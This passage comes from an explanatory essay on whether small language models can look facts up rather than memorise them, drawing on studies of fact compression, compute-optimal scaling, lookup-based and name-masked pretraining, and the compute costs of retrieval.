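Li also tested whether newer models answer more factual questions correctly than older ones of the same size. On many benchmarks, the model size needed for a given score has halved about every three and a half months. If that held for facts, a model of fixed size would gain about 15 points a year on Li's questions. The measured gain was 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li concludes that reasoning can be compressed into fewer weights but facts can't, because a fact such as the year a particular museum opened can't be worked out from other information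 in the weights.

That is true of a single fact, but it doesn't mean small models can't hold more facts. WikiExpert, the model from the Active Reading experiments, recalled far more than Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size. Li's trend is therefore probably flat because developers haven't tried hard to put more facts into small models. WikiExpert needed a huge amount of extra training for its gain, so developers may well have better uses for the money.

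Looking a fact up takes much less compute than training a model to remember it. On SimpleQA questions with a Wikipedia source, putting the right article in Llama 3.1 8B's prompt raised its score about as much as training it with Active Reading did. This is the best evidence that a model can look facts up instead of holding them in its weights, although a real search also has to find the right article.

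Closed-book tests also have faults. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that the original SimpleQA contains some wrong reference answers and over-represents certain topics, and offers a cleaned-up replacement of 1,000 questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test based on what many users ask, with every answer supported by Wikipedia. Its designers kept only questions that were hard for models, so its scores understate how often a model can answer an ordinary question from memory.

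### Knowledge and skill on a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed amount of computing can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. For $p$ weights and $t$ tokens, training takes about

$$B \approx 6\,p\,t$$

operations. A budget of $6\times10^{18}$ pays for 100 million weights and 10 billion tokens, or for 200 million weights and 5 billion tokens.

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) looked for the best split between model size and amount of training text at nine compute budgets, using models with 40 million to 8 billion weights. The best model for questions that depend on knowledge was larger, and trained on less text, than the usual method of choosing a size would give, while the best model for code was smaller and trained on more text. The pattern held for the datasets where the team first noticed it and for others set aside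 as a check.

The team's training mixture contained about three times as much fact-heavy text as code, which could have produced the difference, so the researchers trained models with different shares of each. Increasing the share of either kind moved the best split for that kind towards a larger model. But when knowledge and code had equal shares, knowledge still did best with more weights than code did. Roberts and colleagues think facts are harder to compress. This makes sense, because a programming language has a limited set of rules that recur in every program, while each new museum has its own founding year.

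The equal-share comparison covers only the smallest budget, and the experiment uses code as a proxy for reasoning in general. It does not establish how strongly reasoning depends on facts, since every model learned both reasoning and facts.

In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how skilled a small model can become. They tuned a 3-billion-weight coding model on worked solutions from stronger models, then trained it with reinforcement learning on maths, code and science problems.

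| Model | Weights | AIME 2026 (maths) | LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 73.6 | 56.8 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not disclosed | 91.7 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker matched a model more than 200 times its size at maths and came very close at code, but it was 12 points behind on science questions. Xu and colleagues propose that checkable reasoning compresses into a small set of weights, while broad knowledge needs many.

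The maths and code results strongly support the first half of that proposal, but the science results are weaker evidence for the second half. Qwen3.5-4B is barely larger than VibeThinker but scored six points higher, and the 14-billion-weight Phi model nearly matched DeepSeek. VibeThinker's lower score may therefore come as much from its heavy training on maths and code as from its size. GPQA also tests reasoning as well as knowledge, and graduate textbook science may fit into a small model much more easily than obscure names and dates.

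In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring an 8-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K while training only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Those numbers adjust a network that had already learned arithmetic, English and a great many facts in pretraining, so 26 bytes is not the amount of storage that maths requires. The experiment also can't show which parts of that earlier learning the model could do without.

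### Training on text with the facts taken out

A more direct test is to withhold the facts during pretraining and see what else gets worse. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, did this with about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. A language model marked the specific facts in the text and turned each into a database entry, 54.6 million in all. For the *Oppenheimer* article, an entry might pair the film and "editor" with Jennifer Lame. In the training text, a lookup request and the database's reply then came just before the name.

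The training loss excluded the reply, so training didn't push the new model to memorise "Jennifer Lame". The model did have to learn when to request information and what to request.

The lookup model, which has 382 million weights, wrote biographies in which a trusted source supported 31.9% of the statements. The figure was 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 34.0% for Llama-2 7B. The lookup model did about as well as the ordinary one on five tests of language understanding. Deleting an entry from the database also made the model forget that fact immediately, without retraining.

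The method still relies on the same Wikipedia articles for its facts. It stores the facts in a database instead of in the weights, so factual text is less valuable as training data but no less necessary.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, removed the names themselves. A program replaced people, places and organisations in the pretraining text with placeholders such as PERSON184, using the same placeholder throughout a document. It left dates and numbers alone and missed 10–13% of the names. These are the results for models with 1.7 billion weights and 20 billion tokens of pretraining:

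| Test | Ordinary text | Names masked |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, without the passage | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| SQuAD, with the passage | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| HaluBench (spotting unsupported answers) | 70.4 | 80.3 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions needing several steps) | 66.7 | 71.6 |
| PIQA (practical physical knowledge) | 75.0 | 80.7 |

Factual recall almost disappeared, and everything else improved. Models pretrained on 10 billion tokens and given a search tool showed a similar pattern on questions people had typed into Google. The masked model searched more often (56% of the time versus 41%), got more answers right (44.9 versus 38.2), and gave fewer answers that its sources didn't support. This is what we would expect from Karpathy's argument, since a model that can't rely on its memory has to read its sources.

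There are reasons to be careful with these results. The team tuned every model on each test's own training questions and also masked the names in the tests. A question about who did something then becomes a choice among a few placeholders in the passage, which may be easier than picking out a name. The gain on PIQA is also hard to explain, because questions about everyday physical tasks rarely name anyone. The 20 billion training tokens are also only about 0.3% of what Olmo 3 trained on.

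The masked text still contained a great deal of knowledge. A model can learn from it that films have editors, that directors often work with the same people, and that a company's filings state its revenue. Zhao and colleagues deliberately make the same distinction, keeping general knowledge in the weights, such as that everyone has a birthplace, and moving specific values like Napoleon's date of birth to the database. Both experiments suggest that small models can do without specific facts about named things, but neither tested a model without background knowledge.

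*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) proposes a more thorough separation, in which a model would first learn to reason on artificial tasks and would read from and write to an external memory during training.

### What a model has to know to look things up

Karpathy accepts that a model needs some knowledge. He told Patel that a model that looked everything up couldn't "think in your head", so it would need a basic curriculum without the esoteric facts. In a 2024 post quoted by Simon Willison, he said that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He argued that models would have to get larger before they could get smaller, because rewriting the data in a cleaner form takes a capable model. VibeThinker fits this account, since stronger models wrote its worked solutions.

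Goedecke doubts that anyone can fully separate reasoning from factual knowledge. People learn a method of reasoning from concrete examples, and a model that loses the examples may lose the method too.

Searching also requires knowledge. If someone describes symptoms without knowing the name of the disease, a model that has never learned about the disease may not know which symptom to search for. Almost anyone can answer the StrategyQA question of whether Aristotle used a laptop from a rough idea of when he lived, but a model that sees only a placeholder has to find that out first. Cohen's team gave its models the necessary context for these questions, so the models' scores don't show whether they would have known what to look for. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) says that small models' lack of world knowledge hurts them most on specialised problems,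 which require knowing both the facts of a field and the steps for applying them.

Wikipedia is useful for training models to search. *MaskSearch* (2025) hid one to four names, dates or technical terms in Wikipedia passages and had a model fill them in using a search tool.

A model also has to assess whether what it finds is true. If a web page names the wrong editor for *Oppenheimer*, a model that has learned the right one can detect the conflict, but a model with no memory of the film can't check the page against prior knowledge. HaluBench doesn't measure this ability, because it tests whether an answer agrees with a passage, not whether the passage is true. Prior knowledge can also mislead a model when the page is right and the model's memory is out of date. An experiment that gave both kinds of model false and outdated pages would show which problem is worse.

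Small models often make poor use of good sources as well. Zhao and colleagues also gave a small ordinary model whole Wikipedia articles, and found that irrelevant material could distract it. It still did much better than their lookup model at completing factual statements (75.8% against 58.7%), but worse at writing biographies. Llama 3.1 8B had similar trouble in the Active Reading experiments, where it scored well below the 70-billion-weight version even with the right article in its prompt. The larger model was also instruction-tuned, so size may not account for the whole gap.

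Models can look up procedures as well as facts. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a store of worked procedures that a model can consult while solving a problem. The researchers tested it on a model with 8 billion weights that had probably already trained on similar material. The results were mixed, but the model scored higher on competition maths and coding with the store than without it. So being able to look something up doesn't settle whether a model should also learn it.

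Finally, there is the cost of reading. Producing or reading a token takes about two operations per weight. Suppose a question and its answer come to 40 tokens. A model with 100 billion weights that answers from memory needs

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 40 = 8\times10^{12}$$

operations. A model with 8 billion weights that first reads a 3,000-token article needs

$$2 \times 8\times10^{9} \times 3{,}040 \approx 4.9\times10^{13}$$

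or about six times as many. Goedecke writes that pulling a brief summary from a search is cheaper by several orders of magnitude than relying on a model to know the facts. With a 200-token summary the small model does come out ahead in this example, but only by a factor of two. It has a much bigger advantage in memory, which is what keeps large models off phones. The search itself also takes time, and when one answer determines the next query, the searches have to run one after another.
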